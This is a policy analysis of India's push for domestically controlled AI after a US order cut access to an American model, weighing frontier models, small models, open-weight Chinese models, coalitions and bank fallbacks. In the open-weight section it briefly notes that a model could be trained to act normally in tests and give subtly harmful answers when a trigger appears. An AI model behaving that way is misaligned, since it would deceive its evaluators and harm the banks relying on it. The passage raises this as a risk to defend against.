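Indian ministers had been calling for sovereign AI long before June 2026. Data Center Knowledge's *India Plans To Build Sovereign AI Infrastructure* quotes Rajeev Chandrasekhar, junior electronics minister until 2024, as "determined that we must have our own sovereign AI". On 8 February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised a new Sarvam model as a sign that India's sovereign model strategy was working, according to Lokmat Times' *India’s sovereign AI model strategy delivering results* (2026). A Press Information Bureau document from the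 same month lists "dependence on foreign AI infrastructure" among the barriers that Sarvam's work addresses.

Before the order, though, ministers often made an economic case for local infrastructure. In exchange4media's *India must build AI infrastructure at home*, Vaishnaw argued that AI data centres would create demand for chips and servers made in India. The order gave more weight to a different argument, that India could lose access to technology it was paying for. It most likely added urgency, and perhaps a new justification, to a policy the government already had.

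No official document appears to have confirmed the plan in June. The closest support came on 30 June, when government sources told the news agency ANI that India was backing the development of Indian models to achieve strategic autonomy. Those sources were also unnamed, and ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) does not mention a NITI Aayog review or a new infrastructure strategy. Articles that repeat *The Economic Times* add no independent evidence.

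The report is still probably right that drafting had begun, because this fits what ministers had been saying for years, and asking an advisory body for recommendations commits the government to very little. The details are less certain, particularly the data centres and the choice between two programmes, because they could reflect one official's expectations.

The January 2026 Economic Survey, which warns about scale, also suggests caution about a large building programme. Its chapter on AI, Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, cites limits on capital, computing, energy and infrastructure. It recommends separate approaches for different sectors, developed from the bottom up under a single vision. The Survey does not rule out spending for security, but the Finance Ministry, which prepares it, would also control any new plan's yearly funding.

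### The review assigned to NITI Aayog

NITI Aayog had been working on AI infrastructure for at least a year. In May 2025 it partnered with the consultancy Deloitte to hold a workshop on attracting investment in AI data centres, with participants from ten states. NITI Aayog also launched a report there on speeding up such investment, according to Construction World's *NITI Tech Hub Holds Workshop on Boosting AI Datacentre Investment*. Lokmat Times' *India needs reliable, scalable AI infrastructure* (2025) reports that NITI Aayog saw a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to become a global AI datacentre hub".

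An American company's data centre in Maharashtra counts as a success if the goal is to become a hub, but it may not if the goal is domestic control. The review of June 2026 therefore had to do more than update the earlier work. NITI Aayog had come closer to addressing domestic control in a report on AI and economic growth, which CoinGeek quotes as suggesting that India consider investing in "sovereign infrastructure, including energy, to build resilience". Energy matters because a country that owns every chip in a data centre still cannot run it without power.

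Parliament's IT committee and outside critics had already identified many of the gaps, but the government still had to decide which ones to pay to fill.

Free Press Journal credits NITI Aayog with the original idea for the IndiaAI Mission, so at least one of its proposals has become a national programme. But the Cabinet approved the Mission almost six years after NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy. AI Spectrum India describes the Mission as almost the only follow-up to that strategy, and notes that NITI Aayog's later growth report does not have the status of Cabinet-approved policy. Anything the new review recommended would also lack that status.

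There is fairly good evidence that the plan's workforce aim matches a need in India. In August 2026 the policy think tank The Dialogue published a survey of 308 people and organisations involved in Indian AI. It found that shortages of skilled workers and standardised data held the sector back more than concentrated market power did, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). However, the survey measured obstacles to growth rather than dependence on foreign models. A country with plenty of AI engineers could still depend on American models, as many software companies in Europe do.

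It is also hard to tell how much the existing programme had done to build skills. In a release of 13 February 2026, reproduced in ANI's *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs* (2026), the ministry said the Mission "is supporting" more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students. Those figures total 13,500, exactly the Mission's target for fellowships. Just over 200 students had received one seven months earlier, so the ministry was very likely reporting its target as a count of students.

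### Abhay Karandikar's remarks

Abhay Karandikar, a NITI Aayog member and former director of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, made the clearest statement from anyone at NITI Aayog in an interview with the news agency PTI on 18 June. Outlook Business, which carried the interview, does not connect it with a speech or an official announcement.

Karandikar told PTI that Anthropic's withdrawal of its models under the US order "only reinforces that India will have to become self-reliant in technology development", wording that suggests he already held this view.

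"Maybe in the development of local AI infrastructure and hardware, we are lagging," he said. He added that India did not have its own semiconductor chips or platforms, "but I think we are catching up." He thought the Mission had done a lot in the past year but might need to do more because the technology was moving quickly. He mentioned its support for at least 12 start-ups developing foundation models.

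India had made many more GPUs available to its researchers and companies since 2024, but it had not begun to replace the foreign designs that all of this capacity depended on. Karandikar offered no figures showing that the hardware gap was closing.

He saw deployment at scale as India's main strength. India had taken a lead in digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that government and business use for tasks such as identity and payments. The government was developing AI applications for health, agriculture and education, and NITI Aayog was looking for ways to use AI in services for citizens. Deployment is close to the first aim reported in *The Economic Times*, and India could make rapid progress on it while still depending on foreign hardware.

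Karandikar is a senior official who spoke under his own name, so his remarks carry more weight than an outside expert's. But he was giving his own assessment, hedged with "maybe" and "I think", and he announced no decision. NITI Aayog members advise the government and do not speak for the Cabinet. His remarks also do not confirm the newspaper's account of the plan, since as reported he mentioned neither a new infrastructure strategy nor a review of gaps. They do show that someone inside the body reportedly asked to conduct the review agreed with its premise.

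### What other officials said in June

On Friday 12 June, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, launched Varya, a video model from the Indian start-up Avataar. He called it proof that "India won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature", according to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). He spoke before the US order existed. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter in the early hours of Saturday, Indian time. The Pioneer also published its report on Saturday, so the remark is easy to mistake for a reply to Washington.

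Varya is a 14-billion-parameter model that generates and edits videos. Avataar's chief executive, Sravanth Aluru, claimed it was 27 times faster and cheaper than leading models. Even if that is true, Varya does not replace a model that writes software or finds security flaws, which is what Indian users lost the next morning.

Tejasvi Surya, the member of parliament for Bengaluru South and president of the ruling party's youth wing, responded to the order within a day. India had "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", he said in a statement carried by Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). His constituency is in Bengaluru, where Sarvam and Anthropic's Indian office are based. He holds no ministerial post, so his call for action did not commit the government. Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, does not appear to have commented publicly on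 the order that month.

In Washington on 25 June, Krishnan emphasised reliable access. If India was to use American models, he said, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that he also described a broad recognition in his talks with the Americans that no country could build the whole AI ecosystem alone. His remedy was to diversify supply chains and depend less on any single source.

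This position differs considerably from Karandikar's emphasis on self-reliance a week earlier. The setting explains part of the difference, since an official asking the United States for dependable supplies has little reason to talk about doing without them. The two positions are compatible if self-reliance means having alternatives, but not if it means making everything at home. No official statement in June made clear which the government intended.

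### The 12 projects that India did not choose in response

On 16 June, the news site Business Today reported in *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) that the government had approved 12 AI projects under the Mission. The headline places the approvals "after Anthropic Fable 5 ban", and the article links the projects to a growing need for AI independence. A reader would reasonably conclude that India had responded to the order by funding 12 new models within four days.

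The government had chosen all twelve teams by the end of 2025. It selected Sarvam first, from 67 proposals, then added three start-ups when the Mission's capacity passed 34,000 GPUs (Digital India, *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*) and eight more in September 2025. The eight included the technology company Fractal Analytics and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay (Aryan, *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*). The ANI report of 13 February 2026 gives the total of twelve and names three of the teams, all of which are on Business Today's list. Avataar is also on the list, and it had launched its finished model hours before the order.

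The sums in the article total about Rs 2,194 crore. The article describes Sarvam's Rs 246.72 crore "in compute support" as the largest allocation, but BharatGen's Rs 1,058.52 crore is almost half the total. Sarvam's figure matches the full cost of its GPU award, of which the government reportedly pays only 40%. If other companies have similar terms, public spending on the twelve would be well below Rs 2,194 crore.

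The twelve models that Business Today listed are evidence of what India was doing before it lost access to Fable 5. The Mission had added eight more by August 2026, and it may have chosen some of those after the order.

### What "domestically controlled" could mean

The reports do not define "domestic control." The phrase could refer to where the computers are, who owns them, which country's laws their operator must obey, or whether the service would keep running if a foreign supplier withdrew. The reported plan covers some of these more fully than others.

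| Meaning | What it requires | What the reports mention |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The computers are in India | More data centres in India, to keep processing in the country |
| Ownership | Indian companies or the state own the computers and models | India's "own infrastructure", without naming an owner |
| Legal jurisdiction | No foreign government can give the operator a binding order | No measure |
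| Continuity | Services keep running after a foreign supplier withdraws | The aim of limiting the impact of future restrictions, but no specific measure |

Location is the easiest to achieve and check, and the only one for which the reports describe a concrete step. As with Anthropic's local processing of Indian requests, it can satisfy data rules without protecting users from an order like the one in June.

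While he was a minister, Chandrasekhar distinguished between where AI infrastructure is located and who owns it. He said in Data Center Knowledge that India could be content with any AI ecosystem on its soil, whether Google, Meta or Indian companies drove it, "but we certainly don't think that is enough." By that standard, Google's planned AI hub in Visakhapatnam would not make India's AI domestically controlled. The June report is less clear, because "own infrastructure" could mean computers owned by the state, owned by Indian companies, or simply located in India.

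Ownership is also an issue for models. Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, warned Indians against confusing access with ownership in Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so because his company sells an Indian alternative, but he is right that API access is not ownership.

Legal jurisdiction gets little attention, although it was the decisive problem in June. An American cloud company in Mumbai would have to obey a US order just as Anthropic did. An Indian-owned operator would be less exposed, but US export rules can also cover the re-export of American technology and its transfer within another country. Official descriptions of a system as wholly Indian can leave out its hardware. The Press Information Bureau describes Sarvam's platform as "developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India", but Business Today's *India’s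 AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) points out that Sarvam trained its leading models on imported Nvidia chips with Nvidia's software.

Continuity is closest to the stated purpose of limiting the impact of future restrictions, and it depends on what the supplier withdraws. API access can end within hours, but chips already installed in India would probably keep working. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Business Today that contracts protect installed chips and that an overnight shutdown was unlikely, though he did not rule out software restrictions. Pareekh Jain, a technology consultant, saw more danger in losing future chips, model updates, cloud services and technical support.

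India could get some protection against this without building new data centres. In the same article, Sanchit Vir Gogia, head of the consultancy Greyhound Research, recommended that India make its AI systems portable between suppliers, build fallbacks for critical services, and secure the right to audit and leave its suppliers. A ministry could write such terms into its next contract. These measures would also work with foreign models if there was more than one supplier or an open-weight version that could run on machines in India.

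By early July MeitY had already developed a way to test critical code with models other than Mythos 5. Krishnan told a cybersecurity conference that India wanted access to Mythos 5 to test its own systems but "cannot wait for that process". *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that he put the ministry's alternative at 60–70% of Mythos's ability. Krishnan did not explain how he had measured this or name the models, so they may well have been foreign. If so, the ministry could keep testing code to some extent without Mythos, but it still relied on models India did not own.

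Unnamed officials went further in the same report, saying that India's domestic capability could no longer depend on outside approval. That would require Indian models good enough for the work, at least in the most sensitive areas. By November the government was considering whether to ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). This would protect those users from a foreign cut-off, but they would give up the most capable models while those were still available.

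## The argument in India over what to build

While NITI Aayog was reportedly looking for gaps in India's AI strategy, Indian investors, founders and policy writers were publicly debating how to fill them. Their proposals ranged from a government fund of Rs 500 billion a year to downloading free Chinese models, and several people backed more than one. The proposals differ most in how soon they would help someone who had just lost access to a model.

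### How much a short outage matters

Anthropic restored Fable 5 in under three weeks, and its older models worked throughout the outage that prompted these plans. Every plan requires money or effort, and it is debatable whether such a short outage justifies a national programme, or even paying for a backup at one bank.

The day after service returned, Fortune (2026) argued that the damage could not be undone, because customers now knew it might be unwise to rely on American frontier models for anything essential. Bhushan (2026), in *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*, writes that a capability bought from one foreign provider "can vanish in ninety minutes".

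Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the restriction, but its customers had no notice period of their own. The outage lasted eighteen days, though on the first day customers could not know whether it would ever end. For a bank or a ministry, the time it takes to switch to another model matters most. A bank that can switch within an hour can ignore even a long outage, while one that needs three months to test a replacement would have gone without a model for the whole eighteen days.

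The objection is much stronger against the expensive plans. A short outage is a good reason to keep a fallback but a poor one to spend billions of dollars matching the most advanced models, unless future cut-offs are likely to last longer or cover more models. Kapoor and Zutshi, of the Institute for Competitiveness in India, accept that the US may ease controls again to protect its own AI industry. They argue that India should start anyway because research institutions take a long time to build.

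### Frontier models made in India

The proposal for Rs 500 billion a year came from T. V. Mohandas Pai, a technology investor and former chief financial officer of the IT company Infosys. According to Inshorts' *India way behind on AI, needs ₹50,000 cr/yr fund*, Pai wanted an annual government-backed fund of that size (Rs 50,000 crore, or about $5 billion) for "deep tech and AI". He also wanted a Rs 2 lakh crore guarantee fund to build large cloud services, hardware and chips. The government would repay lenders from the guarantee fund only if borrowers defaulted, so it might never have to pay out most of the money.

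In his reported remarks, Pai did not divide the annual fund between AI and other technology or reserve any of it for frontier models. At Rs 50,000 crore a year, the fund would be about 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly outlay and 50 times its 2026-27 budget. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* wrongly calculates that the plan would quadruple annual spending. The mistake may come from comparing one year of the fund with the whole five-year Mission, since one year of the fund would cost nearly five times as much as the Mission.

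Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, asked more explicitly for a frontier model. He told Bhushan that India needs its own frontier capability so that the people defending its banks and other critical systems never rely on tools that a foreign government can withdraw. This is the strongest argument for the plan, because a slightly weaker model may not be good enough to find software flaws before attackers do.

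Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian business-software company Zoho, thinks the plan is unaffordable. He estimated that entry would cost over $100 billion, which Pai's fund would take roughly two decades to supply. He also said that India could not get all the GPUs even with the money, and that the government had far better uses for tens of billions of dollars.

Vembu's figure is probably too high for a country willing to stay a little behind. Chinese companies have released strong models while spending less than their American rivals, although American companies accuse them of getting there partly by training on American models' answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train its R1 reasoning model. That sum excludes the base model R1 started from, staff and failed experiments, so a laboratory would need a much larger budget.

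Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, made the better objection that talent and access to computing matter more than capital. At the price Sarvam reportedly paid for its H100s, Rs 50,000 crore would rent about 415,000 for a year, eleven times the 38,000 GPUs of all kinds that the Mission had advertised. India would have to import most of those chips before anyone could rent them.

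The January 2026 Economic Survey includes a simulation that supports Mohapatra. Government of India economists modelled data-centre operators competing for finance, GPUs and grid connections over ten years. In the baseline, finance held operators back first, but GPU supply soon became the main limit and remained so. The economists then made credit plentiful and cut investors' required return from 15% to 10%. Fewer operators waited for money, but more waited for GPUs. The economists call the simulation a stress test, not a forecast, and its results depend on their assumptions about how many chips India can get. Still, the second run is close to what Pai proposed, and the extra finance did not produce a matching increase in capacity.

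Kapoor and Zutshi want India to spend on institutions first. They write that India needs "conditions for ten Sarvams" because a country of its size should have many competing laboratories. They don't expect the IT services companies to start these laboratories, since those companies spend little on research. They want India to follow the example of Singapore, which built a biotechnology industry over decades by setting up public research institutes and recruiting foreign scientists.

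The Mission's subsidies were not creating those conditions. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 awards up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen awards to builders of foundation models accounted for Rs 1,058 crore, or 83%, of the Rs 1,275 crore committed. Researchers and students got 0.8%, and some received Rs 18 each. Some imbalance is inevitable because training large models costs far more than most academic work. But future founders of an eleventh or twelfth laboratory are likely to be among the researchers and students who received so little.

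### Smaller models for most work

Vembu said the government should steer Indian organisations towards smaller open-source models from India and China, which he thought they could make work "with a bit of effort". He also wanted deeper research in India. He mentioned that Zoho, his company, was working on models, so it could gain if businesses took his advice. The Next Web describes Vembu as going further than Pai, though he wanted much less public money than Pai did.

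The Economic Survey had reached a similar view five months earlier for different reasons. It recommends small models for particular tasks, which can run on a phone or an ordinary computer. They need few scarce chips, and a hospital or defence unit can keep its data on the premises. Once installed, they would also keep working if the US ordered them cut off. The Survey's examples include a cheap device for oral cancer screening in eastern India and landslide sensors in the Himalayas.

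Small models are less capable. They can sort forms or answer common questions, but Indian programmers had chosen Fable 5 for harder work. According to *India Urged to Build Indigenous AI Models to Avoid Dependence* (2026), the brokerage Bernstein warned that Indian firms could be left with older technology if foreign governments restricted the best models. New Delhi would create the same disadvantage itself if it pushed companies towards small models while the best ones were still on sale. Vembu's plan is therefore much more convincing as a default for routine work than as a rule for everyone.

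### Open-weight models on Indian machines

Organisations that need more power can run a large open-weight model on servers in India. The most capable ones were mostly Chinese. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion article in the *Hindustan Times*, makes the fullest case for using them. It argues that they are about eight months behind Anthropic's best models and cost a fraction as much, and that one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had beaten Fable 5 on some coding tests.

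Downloaded weights are a file of numbers, so they remain usable after a cut-off. Once a bank has copied the file to a server in Mumbai, the server can answer questions without contacting the developer. The developer can't see the questions or end the service, and no government can recall the file. Questions sent through an American model's API go to a company that must obey US orders. The article concludes that the Chinese model may be the more sovereign choice, despite India's poor relations with China.

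Users can also change an open-weight model. Matthan (2025), writing in Mint before the order, gives the example of Perplexity, an American AI search company, which retrained a DeepSeek model to answer honestly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, something DeepSeek's own API would not do. The *Hindustan Times* article reports a similar result from an informal test, in which Chinese models gave mostly neutral answers when non-Chinese companies hosted them and censored answers when Chinese companies did.

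The Takshashila Institution supported this approach before June. Its *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) argues that India gains from having several competing suppliers and would be more dependent if AI had one dominant source. In March, its *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) had already concluded that India might not be able to build every layer at home, and recommended open-source models and wider use instead.

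The *Hindustan Times* article says large Indian firms and regulators avoid Chinese models because they fear backdoors, and that they are confusing the models with Chinese hardware. The article is right that a file of weights cannot send data to Beijing by itself. But it also says a developer could train a model to behave normally in tests and give subtly harmful answers when a particular trigger appears. A model that writes a bank's software could do damage this way without contacting its maker. Closed models carry the same risk, as the article points out, and their owners can change them without telling anyone. A careful bank would review the code any model writes and limit what the model can access, whatever country it comes from.

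The company running a model's servers may be a bigger danger than the model. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminal marketplaces sell stolen records of prompts and answers for around $1,000 a terabyte. Some of these records contain passwords for code repositories or the network addresses of core banking systems. India has no mature security standard for companies that host AI models, so choosing a host in India does not guarantee that data is safe.

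China cannot take back model weights it has already released, but it could stop releasing new ones. According to the *Hindustan Times* article, restrictions could come by early 2028, and Beijing also exported gallium and rare-earth technology freely before restricting them. In *#356 When Will China Block Its Open-weight Models?*, Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution expects gradual limits from late 2028, after a few large firms dominate the Chinese market and foreign developers come to rely on Chinese cloud services. He cites reports that China's commerce ministry has begun consulting AI companies about limits. Both dates are educated guesses. Limits that tie access to diplomatic relations, one form Kotasthane suggests, would be especially bad for India.

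India would then have to use older Chinese weights or find other sources. In August 2026 Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a larger one. Nvidia was reportedly building an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. But American companies may hold back their best work. Matthan had favoured open-weight models until he read that OpenAI had kept its open model, GPT-OSS, below the frontier for safety reasons.

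The GPUs that run Chinese models in India are American designs. If Washington objected to India's use of Chinese AI, it could make new chips harder to buy. The *Hindustan Times* article acknowledges that open weights do not remove this risk. It recommends that India stay on reasonably good terms with the US and take part in Pax Silica, a US-led grouping of countries on AI and chip supply chains. Even the plan that relies least on American models therefore needs American goodwill when India buys chips, though not each time someone uses a model.

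On 17 November 2026, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned of dependence on foreign models in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reported anger online over the company's new product, which gives customers access to models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. EconoTimes' *India's Sarvam Adds DeepSeek Models to Its AI Platform* (2026) describes the product as an expansion of Token Factory, a service that offers several developers' models through one API and runs them on GPUs in India.

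Critics objected that a company with subsidised GPUs was building a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider this a legitimate question, since the government supported Sarvam to create Indian capability. But as protection against a cut-off, Token Factory is close to what the *Hindustan Times* article recommended in July. Its customers still depend on Sarvam, but if Sarvam shut the service, they could run the same DeepSeek weights on another host, which they could not do with Claude.

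### Applications on the best model available

Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder and chairman of Infosys, is the best-known opponent of an Indian race to build large models. In 2024 he said India should become the "use-case capital of the world" and leave spending billions to "the big boys" in Silicon Valley. After the order, social media users recirculated the remark, and Business Today (2026) quoted one who wrote that it had "aged like milk."

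Nilekani does not appear to have answered them publicly. The *Business Today* article, published the day after the order, quotes only his 2024 speech and his 22 May 2026 letter to shareholders, which argued that generative AI had made India's IT services industry more relevant. Outlook Business lists him and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), as arguing for applications, but does not date their remarks. It is therefore unclear whether either man defended or abandoned this view after the cut-off. Both lead companies that earn money by installing other people's technology, and TCS had announced its Claude partnership on 11 June, one day before the order.

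Nilekani's critics also left out half of his 2024 plan. He wanted Indian developers to use the big foreign models to generate training data and then build their own small language models. The small models would keep working if access to the foreign ones were cut off, although developers would lose that source of new data.

The Economic Survey gives the most detailed argument against pursuing scale. It says closing the gap with the few firms that train frontier models would involve "prohibitive fiscal costs", and export restrictions already make the best processors hard to buy. Data centres would compete with homes and factories for electricity, finance and water. One AI data centre can use up to 20 lakh (2 million) litres of water a day, and India's groundwater is already under strain. The Survey also says India benefits from being late, because American companies have taken on huge debts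 with uncertain revenues and India can see how that turns out before copying them.

On the whole, the Survey is closer to Vembu's position than to Nilekani's. It does not recommend simply buying the best model, and it warns that relying on foreign multinationals would leave India "vulnerable to shifts in geopolitics" and limit its diplomatic choices. It calls complete self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor efficient", but says India should insulate critical functions from foreign shocks. It also backs open-weight models, which it says have been catching up with closed ones.

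In *India Risks Permanent Dependence On Foreign AI Tools*, Kanchwala reports Bernstein's reply that applications alone are not enough, because whoever controls the underlying models will decide who can compete. China Money Network's *China’s Low-Cost AI Push Challenges India’s Dependence on Foreign Models* (2026) reports that Bernstein wants India to build specialised models for fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and finance, where Indian companies own useful data. This is a more modest goal than the Indian DeepSeek in the headlines, and the Survey had proposed much the same.

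Indian start-ups also face a commercial risk that doesn't depend on what governments do. Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India, a think tank, points out that the big AI companies could bundle their models with their own applications. A start-up that builds on one of those models would then be competing with its supplier.

### A coalition of exposed countries

The economist Alicia García Herrero and Soumitra Dutta, director of the Portulans Institute, argue that only a couple of states have the means for a frontier laboratory. In *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (ThePrint, 2026), they propose that countries in the same position pool their resources. Taiwan and South Korea would supply computing, the Gulf would supply energy, and Europe would provide research and regulation. Brazil and Indonesia would add large markets, and India would contribute much of the data and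 engineering talent.

They expect the group to bargain better than its members could alone, because its combined output would exceed that of the United States. They compare it with the European Union, whose large market persuades American companies to follow its data-protection rules. Joshi (2026), another Carnegie author, is also hopeful about a middle way. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* argues that most nations cannot realistically achieve complete sovereignty but need not depend on the US or China.

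García Herrero and Dutta do not estimate the coalition's cost. The main drawback for members would be lost freedom, since each would depend on the others for part of the system. The comparison with EU data rules is also weaker than it looks. The EU can fine a company that wants to sell in Europe. In June, Anthropic already wanted to sell to foreigners, but the US government stopped it, so a large market gave customers no direct influence over the people making the decision. The coalition would have to bargain with Washington, on which Taiwan, South Korea and several Gulf states depend for military protection.

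The first steps they identify are small. India and France agreed in June to form a joint working group on AI governance, and Modi pressed for common standards at the G7 summit. A working group does not provide the computing capacity to run software. A coalition could share the cost of models that no member can afford alone, but it would take years to negotiate.

### Making something other countries need

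Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, draws a lesson from the recent history of the chip industry, much of it Dutch. He compares the IndiaAI Mission with the India Semiconductor Mission, a separate government programme that persuaded chip companies to build plants in India. The American memory maker Micron has an assembly and test plant in Gujarat, and Tata has a packaging plant in Assam and plans a chip factory at Dholera. Bhandari complains that Indian papers on AI treat computing power as something to buy and hardly ever as something to make.

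Bhandari's model is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. In the 1990s it was a distant third behind Nikon and Canon. It worked with the lens maker Zeiss, formed a European research consortium in 1998 to develop a technique its rivals thought too hard, and won support from Intel, which did not want to rely on a single supplier. It is now the only company that makes such machines. Bhandari wants India to find a part of the AI supply chain that the leading countries will need and cannot easily get elsewhere, rather than copy ASML's product.

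Bhandari suggests advanced packaging, which places memory and processors close together so that data moves between them faster. India could start with interposers, the thin layers that connect chips in a package. Manufacturers can make them with 65-nanometre equipment, which is decades behind the leading edge. He gives no budget for this.

His evidence for the chip programme is preliminary. At the end of July 2026, the Micron and Tata plants were only "close to" commercial-scale production, and the agreement with ASML was a memorandum of understanding. ASML is also a weak example of independence. Although the company is indispensable, the Dutch government, under American pressure, has stopped it selling its most advanced machines to China. An Indian monopoly on some component might make the US more reluctant to cut India off, but it would take a decade or more to build and could not keep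 any applications running in the meantime.

### One bank under each plan

A hypothetical Indian bank uses one American model, through its API, to answer routine customer questions in Hindi and Tamil, read scanned loan forms, and draft replies to complicated disputes. One night the US government orders the supplier to stop serving foreigners.

| Plan | What the bank needs beforehand | What happens that night |
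|---|---|---|
| Indian frontier model | An Indian supplier whose model is about as good | All three jobs could move, but no such model existed in June 2026 |
| Smaller models | Small models that it has already tested on routine work | Questions and forms continue, and staff take over the disputes |
| Open-weight model in India | A saved copy of the weights, servers, and engineers who can run them | All three jobs continue, probably with weaker drafts on disputes |
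| Best available model | A second supplier and software that can switch to it | All three jobs continue, unless the order covers both suppliers |
| Coalition | An agreement to use a partner country's model | Nothing, until such an agreement exists |
| Making a component others need | Nothing the bank can arrange itself | The bank waits while the government negotiates |

A second American supplier is the easiest backup to arrange, but it gives limited protection. In late June, Indian customers could not use the newest models from either Anthropic or OpenAI, although the companies' older models still worked and would probably have been good enough for this bank.

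The open-weight fallback would be relatively cheap. At the Mission's bid price of Rs 140 per GPU per hour, a server with eight H100s, enough to run many large open models, would cost about Rs 98 lakh (roughly $100,000) a year. A private bank might have to pay more, and would want a second server in case the first failed. Most of the effort would go into testing the replacement, retraining staff and satisfying regulators.

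R. Sridharan (2026), in *What Silicon Valley's Open-Weight AI Push Means for India*, works through a similar case in which a bank combines several of the plans. The bank would run an American open-weight model in its own data centre for anything involving a customer's account, partly to comply with the central bank's rule on payment data. It would use Sarvam's model for ordinary questions in Indian languages and send only its hardest problems to Claude or GPT.

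Sarvam charges roughly Rs 4 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and Rs 16 per million output tokens. If a bank gets a million questions a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, its monthly bill would be about Rs 16,000, less than $200. At that price, the bank has little reason to send routine questions to a frontier model.

Under R. Sridharan's design, the order would interrupt only the hardest work. The bank would still use American chips and an American open model, but it could keep running both without permission. Software such as Nvidia's NeMo Switchyard makes it easier to divide the work by sending each task to a suitable model. Bhushan recommends the same approach for Indian companies generally, with models treated as interchangeable and closed ones used only where they are clearly better.

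### Whether companies changed suppliers

Almost no public data shows whether Indian companies did any of this. The best figure on Indian use, reported by The Next Web, is that Anthropic's annualised revenue in India had doubled since October 2025, but it predates the order. No comparable figure from after June shows whether Indian spending fell, and customers had little time to leave before Fable 5 was restored on 1 July.

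The investment bank Jefferies made the broadest claim about usage, saying in June 2026 that Chinese models were processing significantly more tokens than American ones. China Money Network, which summarises the report, attributes this to price. The claim is not specific to India, and tokens are a poor guide to who has switched, because one company running an automated programming tool can use more of them than thousands of people asking questions.

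Kotasthane writes that Indian companies "are already switching to Chinese LLMs to contain costs". He works at an institute that follows the subject closely, and the claim is plausible given the prices, but he gives no numbers or company names. A firm that moved to DeepSeek to save money would probably have done so without the US order.

Most other reports describe intentions. Open Source For You's *Indian Startups Reassess Foreign AI Dependence After Fable 5* reports that the withdrawal unsettled start-ups and strengthened calls for open-source AI. *Business Today* quotes a developer who said that projects due to run on Fable 5 that day would "come to a grinding halt". This is evidence of disruption, but not of a change of supplier. The Next Web described the TCS partnership as "in limbo" in June, while access was still off, and no later report suggests that TCS cancelled it.

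Investors were backing Indian alternatives, though their plans also predate the order. *Outlook Business*, citing the news site Moneycontrol, reported in June that the IT company HCLTech was likely to put $150 million into Sarvam as part of a $300 million funding round. The talks were already advanced when the order came. Sarvam's decision to sell DeepSeek models in November is better evidence of a change, since a company is unlikely to set up such a service without expecting customers. Sarvam has not published how many customers it has or what they were using before.

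## India's talks with Washington over access to US models

India was asking for access to a restricted American model two months before the June order. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing. Bhandari counts about forty organisations in the first group. Thirty-nine were American, the other was Britain's AI Safety Institute, and none was Indian. Anthropic later said there were roughly 50 initial partners.

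Anthropic imposed this first exclusion without an export order, because it thought a general release of the model was too dangerous. India therefore had to persuade both the company and the US government, and its officials approached both.

### Why India wanted Mythos

A bank that uses an AI model to find flaws in its software can repair them before anyone exploits them, but an attacker who uses one first can break in before the bank knows the flaws exist. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme's first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that forecast, attackers could have one by mid-2027, and countries outside the programme would have had less time to prepare.

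India still benefited partly, because Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, and Indian users receive their software fixes through ordinary updates. But those companies had little reason to search for flaws in code written for Indian banks or government departments.

On 17 April, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, the parent of the payments company Paytm, had asked to test Mythos on their own systems. The government preferred to negotiate for the country. It wanted an arrangement that did not favour particular companies, according to Vision IAS's *India Seeks Fair Mythos Access* (2026), a summary of an *Economic Times* story. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the challenge "unprecedented" and said MeitY was talking to the US government,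 Anthropic and companies already testing the model.

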